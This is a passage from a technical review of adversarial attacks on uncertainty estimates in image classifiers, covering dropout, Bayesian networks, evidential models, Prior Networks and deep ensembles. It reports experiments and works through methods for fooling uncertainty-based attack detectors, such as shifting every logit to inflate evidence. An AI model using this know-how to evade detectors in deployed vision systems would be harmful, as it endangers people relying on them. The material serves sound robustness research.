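The attacker also has to average the predictions before computing the loss, rather than average the losses, as Feng, Rudner and colleagues recommend in *Attacking Bayes* (2024). Suppose two passes give the true class, one of two, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01. If the attacker averages the cross-entropy losses, the second pass contributes a logit gradient about ten times as large as the first, although it is already wrong. If the attacker averages the predictions first, the pass that is still right contributes a gradient about nine times as large as the other. (Carlini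 and Wagner could safely add up losses because theirs stops changing once a network predicts the target class by the margin κ.) With this method, Feng and colleagues used 10 passes at each of 40 steps, or 400 per image, and found no need for more.

When an attacker steers an average prediction μ towards a target G, the gradient of the squared distance is 2(μ − G)∇μ, a product of two averages. Estimating both from the same samples would bias the product, so Arce and colleagues also use a separate set of samples for each. The computation per step then depends mainly on the total number of samples in the two sets.

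An attacker can also use the gradient of the variance, provided the optimisation method can handle its unevenness. Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021), in *Exploiting Epistemic Uncertainty of the Deep Learning Models to Generate Adversarial Samples*, chose dropout partly because its variance is differentiable. They altered images to increase the variance, reasoning that a network makes more mistakes where its uncertainty is high. Adding this to an ordinary label attack raised the success rate from 88.06% to 90.03% on CIFAR-10, and from 82.86% to 89.92% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. A variance detector might well catch these images, whereas the minimum variance attack lowers the variance.

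### Why mutual information looked like the better detector

Smith and Gal argued in 2018 that a detector should use mutual information rather than predictive entropy. They shared the assumption that attacked images lie off the data manifold, and pointed out that an entropy detector would also wrongly flag ambiguous natural images.

To show the difference between entropy and mutual information, they blended pairs of MNIST digits in two ways. Averaging the pixels gives a double exposure that resembles nothing in the training data. The other method used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Blending those numbers gives plausible in-between digits. Entropy was high for both kinds of blend, but mutual information peaked only for the double exposures. At the halfway points between 3,000 random pairs, only mutual information separated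 the two kinds.

They then tested both measures on photographs of cats and dogs, using 20 dropout passes. Against a multi-step label attack with a budget of 5 brightness levels, entropy scored 0.07 and mutual information 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing. Against a one-step attack, mutual information scored only 0.56. The entropy score of 0.07 means that attacked images nearly always had lower entropy than unattacked ones, so a detector that flagged low entropy would have scored 0.93. An attacker could easily evade that detector, though, by stopping a little earlier.

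Smith and Gal also found inputs on which dropout fails. They compressed each MNIST image to two numbers and mapped the network's uncertainty over the resulting plane. Far from any real digit, they found "holes" where the network was confident about meaningless images, including a shapeless smudge that it classified as a 2. They argue that dropout samples only weights close to one good solution, so the masked networks are all variants of that solution and can share its mistakes. Combining several separately trained dropout networks filled some of the holes.

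The result on cats and dogs did not hold up. Feng and colleagues went through the published code and found three errors:

- The network's batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations using statistics of the current batch, were still in training mode. Clean, noisy and attacked images went through in separate batches, so those statistics could reveal which group an image belonged to.
- The code clipped the noisy comparison images to between 0 and 1 although their pixel values ran up to 255. This made them all look alike and gave them very low uncertainty, which flattered the detector because they counted as unattacked.
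- The attack applied softmax twice. A second softmax turns probabilities of 1 and 0 into 0.73 and 0.27, which distorts the loss and weakens the attack.

With the errors fixed, rejecting the most uncertain images no longer improved accuracy on the rest, and mutual information had no advantage over entropy. A stronger attack first fooled the network with dropout switched off, then lowered the uncertainty. It cut accuracy to 2% and also escaped detection.

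These corrections don't affect the result of the blending experiment, which involved no attacks. Mutual information is probably better than entropy for telling ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones. That doesn't mean it is better at detecting attacks, since pushing entropy towards zero also lowers mutual information.

### Would a better Bayesian approximation help?

If the holes arise because dropout covers only a narrow range of the possible weights, covering a wider range might close them. In principle, a Bayesian neural network averages predictions over every setting of the weights, with each setting counted in proportion to its plausibility given the training data. The distribution of plausibility over these settings is called the posterior, and dropout approximates it crudely. Smith and Gal hoped that better approximations would make networks harder to fool as a side effect.

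Feng and colleagues tested this hope on four approximations to the posterior: dropout, two forms of variational inference, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). Variational inference fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, in one form over the network's weights and in the other over the functions it computes. HMC samples weights by simulating physical motion and would reach the exact posterior if it ran for long enough.

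The test set was half clean and half attacked. The system rejected images in order of predictive entropy, and the score was the accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over rejection rates from 0 to 99%. If every attack succeeds and every clean prediction is right, a perfect detector scores about 85, random rejection scores 50, and a detector that always rejects the clean images first scores about 15. The paper gives the extremes as 87.5 and 12.5, which treats the accuracy curves as straight lines. FGSM and PGD were designed only to change the predicted label. A third attack, PGD+, started from PGD's image and ran 40 more steps to lower the predictive entropy within the same perturbation budget.

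| Data and method | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, dropout | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 |
| MNIST, variational (weights) | 75.0 | 35.3 | 20.3 |
| MNIST, variational (functions) | 88.5 | 38.8 | 17.5 |
| MNIST, HMC | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, dropout | 75.3 | 31.9 | 28.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 76.2 | 47.7 | 41.3 |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 77.0 | 22.9 | 19.7 |
| CIFAR-10, variational (functions) | 85.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 |

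Tested on FGSM alone, all of these detectors would have seemed to work, although part of the FGSM column reflects attacks that failed to change the label. PGD defeated dropout without any attempt to evade detection, and the system mostly rejected clean images before attacked ones.

HMC did clearly better, so the quality of the approximation seems to matter. On MNIST, its uncertainty still helped somewhat to identify attacked images, but on Fashion-MNIST it did worse than random rejection. On both datasets, PGD cut its accuracy on attacked images to below 7%. Feng and colleagues used the same attack settings for every method, so HMC's lead may shrink under an attack tuned to it. HMC is also barely usable in practice. The team could run it only on a network of about 100,000 parameters, and on MNIST with 10,000 training images, so these results don't show whether exact inference would protect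 a network as large as a camera system needs.

The budgets were also large, with 0.3 on MNIST equal to about 77 brightness levels. At smaller budgets, the Bayesian networks were not markedly more accurate than ordinary ones, but the paper leaves detection at those budgets to future research.

In 2020, Ginevra Carbone and colleagues reported that HMC networks kept 97% accuracy on MNIST under a 40-step PGD attack. Feng and colleagues later checked the code and found that very large logits had caused numerical overflow, which set many of the gradients used by the attack to zero. The code also averaged gradients instead of attacking the average prediction, and applied softmax twice. After the corrections, accuracy under the same attack was 2.2%.

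### Unfamiliar inputs

A detector also needs to assign high uncertainty to images of things the network never learned. Feng and colleagues gave the digit networks pictures of clothes, perturbed to lower the entropy of the networks' predictions. Dropout's score fell from 83.9 to 20.0, and HMC's from 83.9 to 47.2. For CIFAR-10 networks shown photographs of house numbers, dropout and both variational methods fell to about 15.3, practically the lowest score possible, because the networks were more confident about the house numbers than about nearly all the animals and vehicles they had trained on.

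In a similar test in 2025, Arce and colleagues attacked a small variational network with two hidden layers of ten units, trained on MNIST. They raised the entropy of its predictions on digits by steering the average prediction towards equal probability for every class, and lowered the entropy on unfamiliar letters, which was harder. Still, a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.5, or about 5 brightness levels per pixel if spread evenly, nearly erased the difference in entropy between the two groups. The attacks also sharply reduced the system's accuracy when it kept only its most certain predictions, however many it kept.

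The experiment tried only to raise the entropy of digits and to lower that of letters. Because the direction of the attack and the kind of image changed together, the results don't quite show that a model's uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs is harder to remove than its confidence about familiar ones is to destroy. The linear two-class example also showed a gap between the two goals, even though its inputs didn't differ in familiarity.

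The same paper contains a case in which Bayesian uncertainty does resist manipulation. For linear regression with known noise σ², exact inference is possible, and the predictive variance at input x is

xᵀΛ⁻¹x + σ²

where Λ grows with the amount of training data. An attacker can never push this below σ². With two independent inputs of standard deviation 1, σ² = 1 and 700 training points, quadrupling the variance would mean moving x to about 46 units from the centre of the data. With 10 training points, about 6 units would do. Arce and colleagues accordingly found such attacks ineffective on the large dataset. They became possible again when the two inputs were almost perfectly correlated, because the data then left one direction nearly unexplored. Image networks have thousands of inputs, many of them correlated, and no exact formula for the variance.

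### What a test on landmine images can establish

Papers still report favourable results for dropout. Lekhak and colleagues (2025) tested it on a landmine classifier, a 50-layer network with a single dropout layer that switches off 10% of the units just before the output. They ran each image through the network 100 times and published the uncertainty of one image under several attacks.

| Version of the image | Uncertainty |
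|---|---|
| Clean | 0.222 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.001 | 0.278 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 0.434 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.05 | 0.555 |
| PGD, ε = 0.02 | 2.454 |
| PGD, ε = 0.03 | 5.614 |

This shows that a label attack can raise this network's dropout variance, as most of the attacks in the 2017 experiments did. Showing that the variance can be used to detect attacks would also require a threshold and a count of false alarms. The network correctly classified one noisy training image with an uncertainty of 0.839, and any threshold low enough to catch the FGSM versions would have flagged that image too.

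The size of the PGD values raises a further doubt. The variance of a probability cannot exceed 0.25, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so these figures presumably describe logits. With dropout only before the last layer, a logit is a weighted sum of features h_i with weights w_i, and its variance over masks is

(0.1/0.9) Σ_i w_i² h_i²

If an attack doubles every feature, the logits roughly double and their variance across dropout passes quadruples, but larger logits usually make the softmax more confident. Suppose the wrong class leads by 12 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.4 (a variance of about 5.8). Practically every pass would still give the wrong class a probability above 0.99. The rising variance could therefore be a sign that the network is assigning more confidence to the wrong class, and a fusion system that calculated uncertainty from the probabilities would detect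 almost no disagreement between passes.

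## Does evidential learning report low evidence under attack?

An evidential network computes its uncertainty from the amount of evidence it outputs, so it can flag an attacked image only if the attack lowers that evidence. Weak attacks often do, but stronger ones tend to leave the evidence about as high as before and sometimes raise it, even when the attacker only wants to change the label.

### The 2018 test

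Sensoy and colleagues used FGSM at increasing perturbation budgets to attack small networks trained on MNIST and on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. On MNIST, dropout kept the highest accuracy but was confident in all its predictions, including the wrong ones, while the evidential network had very high uncertainty where it was wrong. On the five CIFAR-10 classes, the other methods were confident in their mistakes and the evidential network was less confident in its own. Sensoy and colleagues left deep ensembles out of the comparison "for fairness", because they had trained their ensemble on adversarial examples.

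The FGSM result from Sensoy and colleagues doesn't show that vacuity, the uncertainty due to low evidence, went up. They measured uncertainty as predictive entropy divided by its maximum, to put all the methods on one scale. Entropy can also be high when there is plenty of evidence split equally among the classes. And FGSM attacks the label, so it may well leave inputs near the decision boundary, where uncertainty is high anyway.

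The network's design may also have helped. It turned each logit into evidence with a ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. On a clear image of a 7, the logit for 7 is large and the others are probably negative. The ReLU is flat below zero, so an attack that follows the gradient of the evidential loss removes evidence for the 7 without adding any for the other digits, and vacuity rises. This is a conjecture, as the 2018 paper doesn't analyse its result this way. If it is right, an attacker could get around the problem by working with the logits before the ReLU.

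*Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) applied the same idea to networks that predict quantities. Under FGSM, uncertainty rose steadily with the perturbation budget and was concentrated in the parts of the image where the errors were. The paper says the test is not meant as a defence against state-of-the-art attacks. Others have since tried to build defences on the idea. For example, *AEGIS* (2026) uses evidential learning in a framework for detecting adversarial inputs to vision sensors.

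### How a shift in the logits becomes evidence

Adding the same number c to every logit does not change the softmax output, because it multiplies the numerator and the denominator by exp(c). *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* points this out and adds that the same shift changes the total evidence in an evidential network.

The effect is largest when the network computes evidence as e_k = exp(z_k), which is a common choice. Adding c to every logit then multiplies the evidence for every class by exp(c). If the total evidence was E, the vacuity becomes

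u = K / (K + E · exp(c))

With ten classes and total evidence of 10, the Dirichlet strength S is 20 and the vacuity is 10/20 = 0.5. If evidence is the exponential of the logits, raising every logit by 2.3 increases the total evidence to about 100 and S to about 110, so the vacuity falls to 10/110, or 0.09.

Suppose the evidence of 10 consisted of 6 units for "cat" and 4 for "dog", with almost nothing for the other classes. Softmax would give "cat" a probability of 0.6 both before and after the shift. The evidential probability of "cat" rises from 7/20 = 0.35 to 61/110 = 0.55. The label stays the same, but a fusion system that uses vacuity to weight its streams would rely on this one far more.

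In the linear classifier used earlier, moving z by 2.3 took an ε of 0.0046, or 1.2 brightness levels. If the overall level of the logits is as sensitive to the input as z was, lowering a network's reported uncertainty from half the maximum to near zero takes about as large a perturbation as flipping a prediction made with probability 0.9.

With a ReLU, the same shift of 2.3 adds evidence instead of multiplying it. If all 10 units of evidence belong to one class and the other nine logits are well below zero, the total evidence rises to 12.3 and the vacuity only falls to 0.45. If the other nine logits are exactly zero, all ten classes gain 2.3 units, so the total rises to 33 and the vacuity falls to 0.23. Raising one class from 10 to 100 units requires a shift of 90.

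Softplus, log(1 + exp(z)), is nearly exponential for negative logits and nearly linear for positive ones. Adding 2.3 to the logit therefore raises evidence of 0.05 to about 0.4, an eightfold increase, but raises evidence of 10 only to 12.3.

This doesn't prove that ReLU networks are harder to attack. If a ReLU network assigns 100 units of evidence to a clear image and none to a blank one, its logits vary by at least 100 between the two, so they probably respond more steeply to each pixel. The attacker's budget limits the change in the pixels, not in the logits. Only experiments can show which type of network gains more evidence per brightness level, and none of the experiments below does.

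Training does little to stop the total, S, from drifting. Sensoy and colleagues considered three losses. One of them, log S − log α_y, where y is the true class, depends only on the ratio α_y/S, so doubling every α leaves it unchanged. The squared-error loss they preferred includes the term p_k(1 − p_k)/(S + 1) for each class, which shrinks as S grows and so rewards more evidence. Their penalty acts only on evidence for wrong classes. Training doesn't limit evidence for the right class or determine how evidence should change when a training image's pixels shift by a few brightness levels.

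Critics of evidential learning have shown that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for learning a distribution over class probabilities, so no loss is guaranteed to be lowest when the reported uncertainty is right. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* accepts this criticism but argues that evidential scores often rank inputs well in practice. That may be true of clean inputs, but if the loss doesn't determine the amount of evidence, an attacker may be able to change that amount.

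### Four Dirichlet models on three tasks

The most thorough test is the one by Kopetzki and colleagues, who attacked four models that output a Dirichlet distribution:

- EvNet is the evidential network of Sensoy and colleagues.
- PriorNet also trains on unfamiliar images, for which it learns to output a flat Dirichlet.
- DDNet is a single network trained to imitate the predictions of an ensemble, here of five networks.
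- PostNet estimates how densely the training data surround an input and derives evidence from that.

The experiments used two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and two tables of measurements, one with 49 readings of the currents in an electric motor. The attacks were limited by the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation of length 0.1, spread evenly, changes each value by about half a brightness level. A length of 0.5 changes each value by about 2.3 levels, and a length of 1.0 by about 4.6.

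Each Dirichlet gives three measures of uncertainty. Precision is the sum of the α_k, so it ranks EvNet's predictions in exactly the reverse order of vacuity. Mutual information has the same meaning as for ensembles. Differential entropy measures how widely the Dirichlet spreads over the possible sets of class probabilities, and it depends on both the total evidence and how the classes share it. With ten classes and no evidence, it is −12.8. Forty units of evidence lower it to −26.2 if they all go to one class, but only to −17.0 if the classes share them equally, although vacuity is 0.2 in both cases.

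The first task was to tell right predictions from wrong ones under a PGD label attack. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, where "precision" here means the share of accepted predictions that are right. A random ranking would score about the same as the model's accuracy, so the table shows accuracy in brackets.

| Model, CIFAR-10 | No attack | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
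| EvNet | 97.9 (89.8) | 85.9 (71.7) | 57.2 (48.8) | 10.2 (11.5) | 4.0 (2.7) |
| PostNet | 98.7 (89.5) | 88.6 (73.5) | 56.2 (51.7) | 7.8 (13.2) | 1.2 (2.2) |
| DDNet | 97.6 (86.1) | 91.8 (73.9) | 78.3 (59.1) | 18.1 (20.5) | 0.8 (1.5) |
| PriorNet | 92.9 (88.2) | 77.7 (77.8) | 60.5 (68.4) | 37.6 (54.0) | 24.9 (37.9) |

Much of the fall in these scores is simply the fall in accuracy. But at a radius of 0.5 all four models do worse than a random ranking, so their wrong predictions tend to look more certain than their right ones. PriorNet's certainty is already uninformative at 0.1. The attacker had not tried to influence the uncertainty at all. (The preprint prints identical CIFAR-10 figures for differential entropy and for precision in this task and the next, which looks like a copying error, so they could belong to either measure.)

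The second task was to detect the attacked images. A score of 50 is chance, and the lowest possible score, about 31, means that every attacked image was rated more certain than every clean one. Against FGSM on CIFAR-10, EvNet's score rose from 57.8 at a radius of 0.1 to 72.5 at a radius of 4, consistent with what Sensoy and colleagues had found. Against PGD it fell from 48.4 to 42.5. PostNet started higher, at 66.9 at a radius of 0.2, but then dropped to 31.2, almost the minimum. In one example, PGD changed the predicted class of a frog image to deer or bird, and the precision was at least as high as for the original image.

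PostNet's one success was on the motor readings, where it detected attacks of radius 4 almost perfectly, with a score of 99.0. But an attacker can choose a smaller radius. A radius of 0.5 was enough to cut PostNet's accuracy on this data to 4%, and the detection score there was 36.9.

For the third task, Kopetzki and colleagues switched to uncertainty attacks. The models had to separate CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers, which were not in their training data. The attacker either raised the models' uncertainty on the CIFAR-10 images or lowered it on the house numbers. A score of 50 is equivalent to guessing, and 0 means the ranking is completely reversed. When the attack targeted differential entropy and the same measure was used for detection, every model scored below 50 at a radius of 0.5, whichever group the attacker perturbed.

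EvNet's results for perturbed house numbers show which measure gave way first. In each row, the attacker targets the measure that the detector uses.

| EvNet's measure | No attack | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential entropy | 88.0 | 72.0 | 60.7 | 47.9 | 42.1 |
| Mutual information | 63.3 | 31.1 | 24.4 | 17.7 | 15.0 |
| Precision (equivalent to vacuity) | 61.2 | 29.4 | 23.0 | 16.8 | 14.2 |

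Vacuity failed first, just before mutual information. It was a weak signal even without an attack, and a change of half a brightness level per value was enough to make the house numbers look more familiar than the CIFAR-10 images. When networks trained on MNIST had to recognise Japanese characters as unfamiliar, EvNet's vacuity scored 35.9 without an attack, while its differential entropy scored 81.2. On the house numbers, however, the precision of PostNet and DDNet scored 87.4 and 84.9 without an attack and stayed above 50 up to a radius of 0.2.

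The direction of the attack also mattered. At a radius of 0.1, adding evidence to the house numbers cut EvNet's precision score from 61.2 to 29.4, while removing evidence from the CIFAR-10 images cut it only to 49.4. This fits the scaling argument, since evidence has no upper limit. For differential entropy, however, raising the uncertainty of familiar images did more damage at most radii.

The two measures differed even more under label attacks on MNIST. At a radius of 1.0, about 9 brightness levels per pixel, EvNet's differential entropy detected attacked digits with a score of 75.9, but its precision scored 42.7. The attack made the network look less certain by differential entropy but more certain by precision. This can happen if the perturbation adds evidence and also divides it among more classes, in which case vacuity alone would show only the increase in evidence.

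In 2021, Kopetzki and colleagues concluded that these models did not solve any of the three tasks robustly, and they added a defence based on median smoothing.

### Penalising evidence for wrong classes

Kopetzki and colleagues give EvNet's loss as the squared error alone, without the penalty on wrong evidence that Sensoy and colleagues used. If they trained it that way, the missing penalty could explain some of the poor vacuity scores. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (Pandey, Choi and Yu, 2025) examines what the penalty does and how the choice of activation function changes training.

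Pandey and colleagues found that ReLU evidence is a poor choice for anything much harder than handwritten digits. If every logit for a training image is negative, the evidence and its gradient are both zero, so the network learns nothing from that image. On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer ReLU network averaged 19.5% accuracy over three runs, against about 95% with softplus or exponential evidence. On CIFAR-100 it reached 55.5%, against about 76% with the other two. They also prove that exponential evidence gives the largest gradient when all the logits are negative. That is a good reason to use it, but it is also the version in which a small shift in the logits multiplies the evidence.

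They then used FGSM to attack exponential networks trained on CIFAR-100 with the loss log S − log α_y, which depends only on the ratio of S to α_y. Without the penalty, accuracy fell as the perturbation budget grew but vacuity stayed low, so the networks reported high evidence for wrong predictions. With a stronger penalty, vacuity rose under attack, much as in the 2018 test.

Leaving out the penalty also had a visible effect without an attack. In a face-restoration network that chose among 1,024 classes, vacuity without the penalty ranged only from about 0.0015 to 0.005, for right and wrong choices alike. Those values correspond to totals of roughly 200,000 to 680,000 units of evidence, which shows that the number of units means little in itself.

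However, the penalty lowers accuracy. With a weight of 1, a standard evidential network's accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images fell to 34.3%, because it gave nearly equal probabilities to all classes for many of them. Its calibration error was only 1.6%, because its low confidence matched its low accuracy. Pandey and colleagues added a term that raises the true class's logit when it is negative, most strongly when vacuity is high. This brought accuracy back to about 70% with the same penalty, but the calibration error rose to 26.4% because the network was underconfident. In a fusion system, an underconfident stream has too little influence even without an attack.

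The vacuity experiment used only one dataset, one activation function and one attack, FGSM. In the earlier study, EvNet also detected FGSM images reasonably well but then failed against PGD. It is still unknown whether a well-penalised network keeps its vacuity high when the attacker deliberately adds evidence.

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* uses evidential adversarial training with a term that aligns the outputs for clean and attacked images. Without that term, average accuracy over clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images was just 20.1%, and the paper concludes that the clean evidential loss is not robust. But that average means accuracy on clean images was at most about 40%, so the network had not learned to classify clean images properly either. The low average therefore reflects poor training more than the effect of attacks.

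### Do Prior Networks make adaptive attacks more expensive?

The main evidence in favour of Dirichlet models comes from *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019), in which Malinin and Gales trained networks to recognise attacks. For a clean image, the target was a sharp Dirichlet centred near the correct class, with α of 101 for that class and 1 for each of the others. For an image perturbed with FGSM, the target was a wide Dirichlet that still favoured the correct class, with α of 2 for that class and 1 for each of the others. The network should therefore classify the attacked image correctly but report high uncertainty.

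Malinin and Gales tested these networks with an adaptive white-box attack, a version of PGD with momentum and a budget of 30 brightness levels. The attack was designed to swap the probabilities of the two most likely classes and leave the rest alone, which would keep the entropy the same. The detector used mutual information. They set the detector's threshold where the share of missed attacks equalled the share of false alarms, and used that share as the joint success rate, which has a maximum of 0.5, when the detector is guessing.

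After 1,000 attack iterations on CIFAR-10, the joint success rate was 0.25 against the Prior Network and 0.5 against every alternative, including dropout and a network with standard adversarial training. The Prior Network's advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100. Malinin and Gales also computed attacks on an otherwise identical network with a different random initialization, and these failed entirely against the Prior Network.

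These results support the claim that the attack now takes more computation, at least on CIFAR-10, though the total is still not very large. A thousand iterations on a single network is less work than the 4,500 gradient computations per image that Ledda and colleagues used on dropout in 2023.

Kopetzki and colleagues show that a Dirichlet output is not enough for robustness, but they don't test the 2019 claim that adversarial training of a Prior Network makes it harder to attack, because they trained their PriorNet on unfamiliar photographs and not on attacked images. Their PriorNet kept more of its accuracy under label attack than the other models (37.9% at a radius of 1.0, where the others had less than 3%), but its detection score on CIFAR-10 never exceeded 56 against PGD, and uncertainty attacks defeated it at smaller radii than the other three. It also seems to have been a much weaker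 model than the one Malinin and Gales trained. Its mutual information scored 48.0 at telling clean CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, no better than guessing, while Malinin and Gales had reported 98.2 with the same two datasets and the same kind of extra training images.

A better reason for doubt is that the attack Malinin and Gales used targeted only the class probabilities, which depend on the differences between logits. In a Prior Network α_k = exp(z_k), with no 1 added, so raising every logit by 2.3 multiplies every α by ten and leaves the probabilities unchanged. For the wide Dirichlet with α of 2 and nine 1s, that would cut the mutual information from 0.34 to 0.04. The attack objective in the 2019 experiment did not explicitly reward such a shift. Malinin and Gales also tried an objective that takes the whole Dirichlet into account, but they found it harder to optimise and less aggressive,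 so they left it out of the main comparison. They tested only attacks that limit the change to each pixel, and suggest trying Carlini and Wagner's attack, which instead limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation.

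## Are deep ensembles harder to fool than dropout or a single network?

Deep ensembles are harder to fool when the perturbation is tiny or when the attacker doesn't have the members' parameters. The advantage seems to disappear when the attacker has the parameters and takes many steps. In one such test, the ensemble's uncertainty fell much further than that of networks trained with dropout.

Deep ensembles do well on clean data. In 2016, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that an ensemble beat dropout on accuracy and on two scores for the quality of its probabilities when the number of ensemble members equaled the number of dropout passes. Two studies, from 2021 and 2023, ran uncertainty attacks on both methods and reached opposite conclusions.

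### Up to ten networks on ImageNet

In the 2021 paper *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv tested ACE, their attack that leaves every predicted label unchanged, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They attacked a single ResNet50 (a standard 50-layer classifier) and ensembles of three, five and ten separately trained ResNet50s. An ensemble's confidence was the average of its members' softmax scores. The table gives AURC times 1,000 for an attacker with white-box access.

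| Networks | No attack | ε = 0.00005 | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 | Worst possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.9 | 86.1 | 269.0 | 555.4 | 582 |
| 3 | 65.3 | 74.4 | 176.9 | 533.4 | 565 |
| 5 | 63.8 | 71.2 | 154.8 | 523.3 | 559 |
| 10 | 63.0 | 68.8 | 133.7 | 510.5 | 556 |

The last column is calculated from each model's accuracy, not measured. If a share r of the predictions is wrong and every wrong one ranks above every right one, the error rate is 1 until coverage reaches r, and r/c at any larger coverage c. The area under the curve is therefore r + r ln(1/r). For the single ResNet50, r is 0.24 and the area is 0.582.

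At ε = 0.0005, the attack moved the single network's score 39% of the way from its clean value to the worst possible value, compared with 18% for the ensemble of five and 14% for the ensemble of ten. At ε = 0.005, the figures were 95%, 93% and 91%. So the scores converge at the larger budget partly because they are all close to the worst possible value.

The log loss, −ln of the probability that a model gives the true class, better separates the ensemble from the single network. At ε = 0.005, the average log loss rose from 0.96 to 3.24 for the single network and from 0.87 to 2.10 for the ensemble of ten. The geometric mean probability of the true class fell from 0.38 to 0.04 in the single network and from 0.42 to 0.12 in the ensemble. The attack put the ensemble's predictions in almost the worst possible order, but distorted its probabilities less than the single network's.

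To cause the same increase in AURC, an attacker would need roughly twice the ε against the ensemble of five as against the single network, and nearly three times the ε against the ensemble of ten. These ratios compare the ensembles at ε = 0.0005 with the single network, which would suffer the same increases at about 0.00023 and 0.00018 respectively if AURC rises linearly between the measured values of ε.

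An ensemble gains this much because no perturbation works equally well against every member. In the linear two-class example, the logit moves by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which was 500. If five such classifiers have unrelated weights, the weights partly cancel when averaged, and the sum falls to about 500/√5, or 224. The attacker then needs an ε 2.2 times as large to move the logit as far, or 3.2 times as large for ten classifiers. If the classifiers had identical weights, the attacker would not need a larger ε. The ImageNet estimates are close to the figures for unrelated weights, but the comparison is loose because AURC isn't a logit.

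For most uses, though, a perturbation of ε = 0.0005 is too small to matter. It is about an eighth of a brightness level, so saving the image to an ordinary file would round it away. A perturbation of ε = 0.005, or 1.3 levels, could survive in a file, and at that size even an ensemble of ten networks ranked its predictions almost as badly as possible.

### Dropout beside plain softmax

In their 2021 study, Galil and El-Yaniv tested dropout on two other classifiers, MobileNetV2 and VGG16, so they did not compare dropout with an ensemble of the same architecture. Each network's plain softmax score can serve as a baseline instead. The table below shows AURC times 1,000 under white-box access. The dropout rows use predictive entropy over 30 passes as the uncertainty estimate. The attacker targets either that entropy or the softmax score of a single pass with dropout switched off.

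| Network and estimate | Attacker's target | No attack | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, softmax | Softmax | 89.7 | 377.3 | 624.8 |
| MobileNetV2, dropout | Softmax | 94.7 | 343.2 | 622.9 |
| MobileNetV2, dropout | Dropout entropy | 94.4 | 323.1 | 587.6 |
| VGG16, softmax | Softmax | 80.5 | 361.7 | 572.3 |
| VGG16, dropout | Softmax | 86.0 | 333.7 | 502.9 |
| VGG16, dropout | Dropout entropy | 85.8 | 312.8 | 433.9 |

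Dropout ranked predictions slightly worse than softmax before the attack and slightly better under it. At ε = 0.0005, the attack's increase in the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC, where lower is better) was 12 to 14% smaller with dropout than with plain softmax. The increase was 54% smaller with an ensemble of five ResNet50s than with a single ResNet50.

Attacking plain softmax damaged dropout's uncertainty estimates more than attacking dropout's entropy did. The same happened when Galil and El-Yaniv used the variance of ten passes as the estimate. At ε = 0.005, the attack on softmax raised AURC to 624 for MobileNetV2 and 566 for VGG16, while the attack on the variance raised it to 453 and 415. They suggest that the softmax score gives the attacker more direct control over the distance to the decision boundary. An attacker may therefore not need to know that a system uses dropout,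 and may need only one gradient from the ordinary network instead of an average over 30 passes.

An exception is VGG16 with ten passes instead of 30, where attacking the entropy at ε = 0.005 gave an AURC of 521, compared with 408 for attacking softmax. Attacking the entropy was also slightly more harmful for both networks at the smallest budget, 0.00005.

### The opposite result on CIFAR-10

Ledda and colleagues attacked ensembles of five networks in 2023, along with two kinds of dropout. Some networks were trained with dropout after every convolutional and linear layer, at rates of 10, 30 or 50%. Others had dropout added only after training, which the researchers call post hoc dropout. All were residual networks of 18, 34 or 50 layers, trained on CIFAR-10. The attacks aimed to lower the uncertainty, using 150 PGD steps and budgets from 1 to 8 brightness levels.

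Before the attacks, the ensembles and the networks trained with dropout had similar uncertainty. At 8 levels, every attack brought the ensembles' variance down to around 0.000001, while that of the networks trained with dropout stayed around 0.0001. The ensembles' entropy also fell considerably. Post hoc dropout started with a higher variance, which made it harder to bring close to zero. Ledda and colleagues concluded, with some surprise, that ensembles were the least robust of the methods they tested.

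They then mixed 600 CIFAR-10 test images with 900 images from CIFAR-100, whose classes the networks had never learned, and perturbed only the unfamiliar ones. The system rejected the most uncertain images first. Without an attack, all the methods tended to reject unfamiliar images before CIFAR-10 images, but this order reversed as the attack budget grew. If the reversal were complete, rejecting 40% of the set would leave only unfamiliar images, and the system would misclassify all of them. At 8 levels, the stabilising attack completely broke the ensembles and post hoc dropout. Networks trained with dropout were the most robust, particularly against the minimum variance attack.

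Some of the variance that survives an attack may depend more on the attack than on the network. Ledda and colleagues also applied post hoc dropout to a network that assigns a class to every pixel of a photograph. The minimum variance attack, with a budget of 2 levels, left high uncertainty along the edges of objects, where the predicted class has to change abruptly. An attack that pushed every pixel towards the most common class, usually the background, removed both the edges and the uncertainty along them.

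### Why the two tests disagree

The studies disagree partly because they used different perturbation budgets. The 2021 study found the clearest advantage for ensembles at ε = 0.0005, while the variances of 0.000001 and 0.0001 come from a budget about 63 times as large. The two ranges come close only at around one brightness level, where the 2021 study found little advantage left, so the studies agree more on this point than their conclusions suggest.

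The number of steps probably matters as much. ACE follows a single gradient, taken at the original image. Feng and colleagues (2024) show that a single-step attack can make models that average several predictions look much more robust than they are. At a budget of 8 levels on CIFAR-10, one step of a label attack left a single network with 24% accuracy, dropout with 26% and a variational network with 44%. After 40 steps, all three had between 4 and 6%. Similarly, when the attack lowered the uncertainty on photographs of house numbers, one step reduced dropout's detection score only from 77.5 to 75.3, whereas 40 steps reduced it almost to the minimum.

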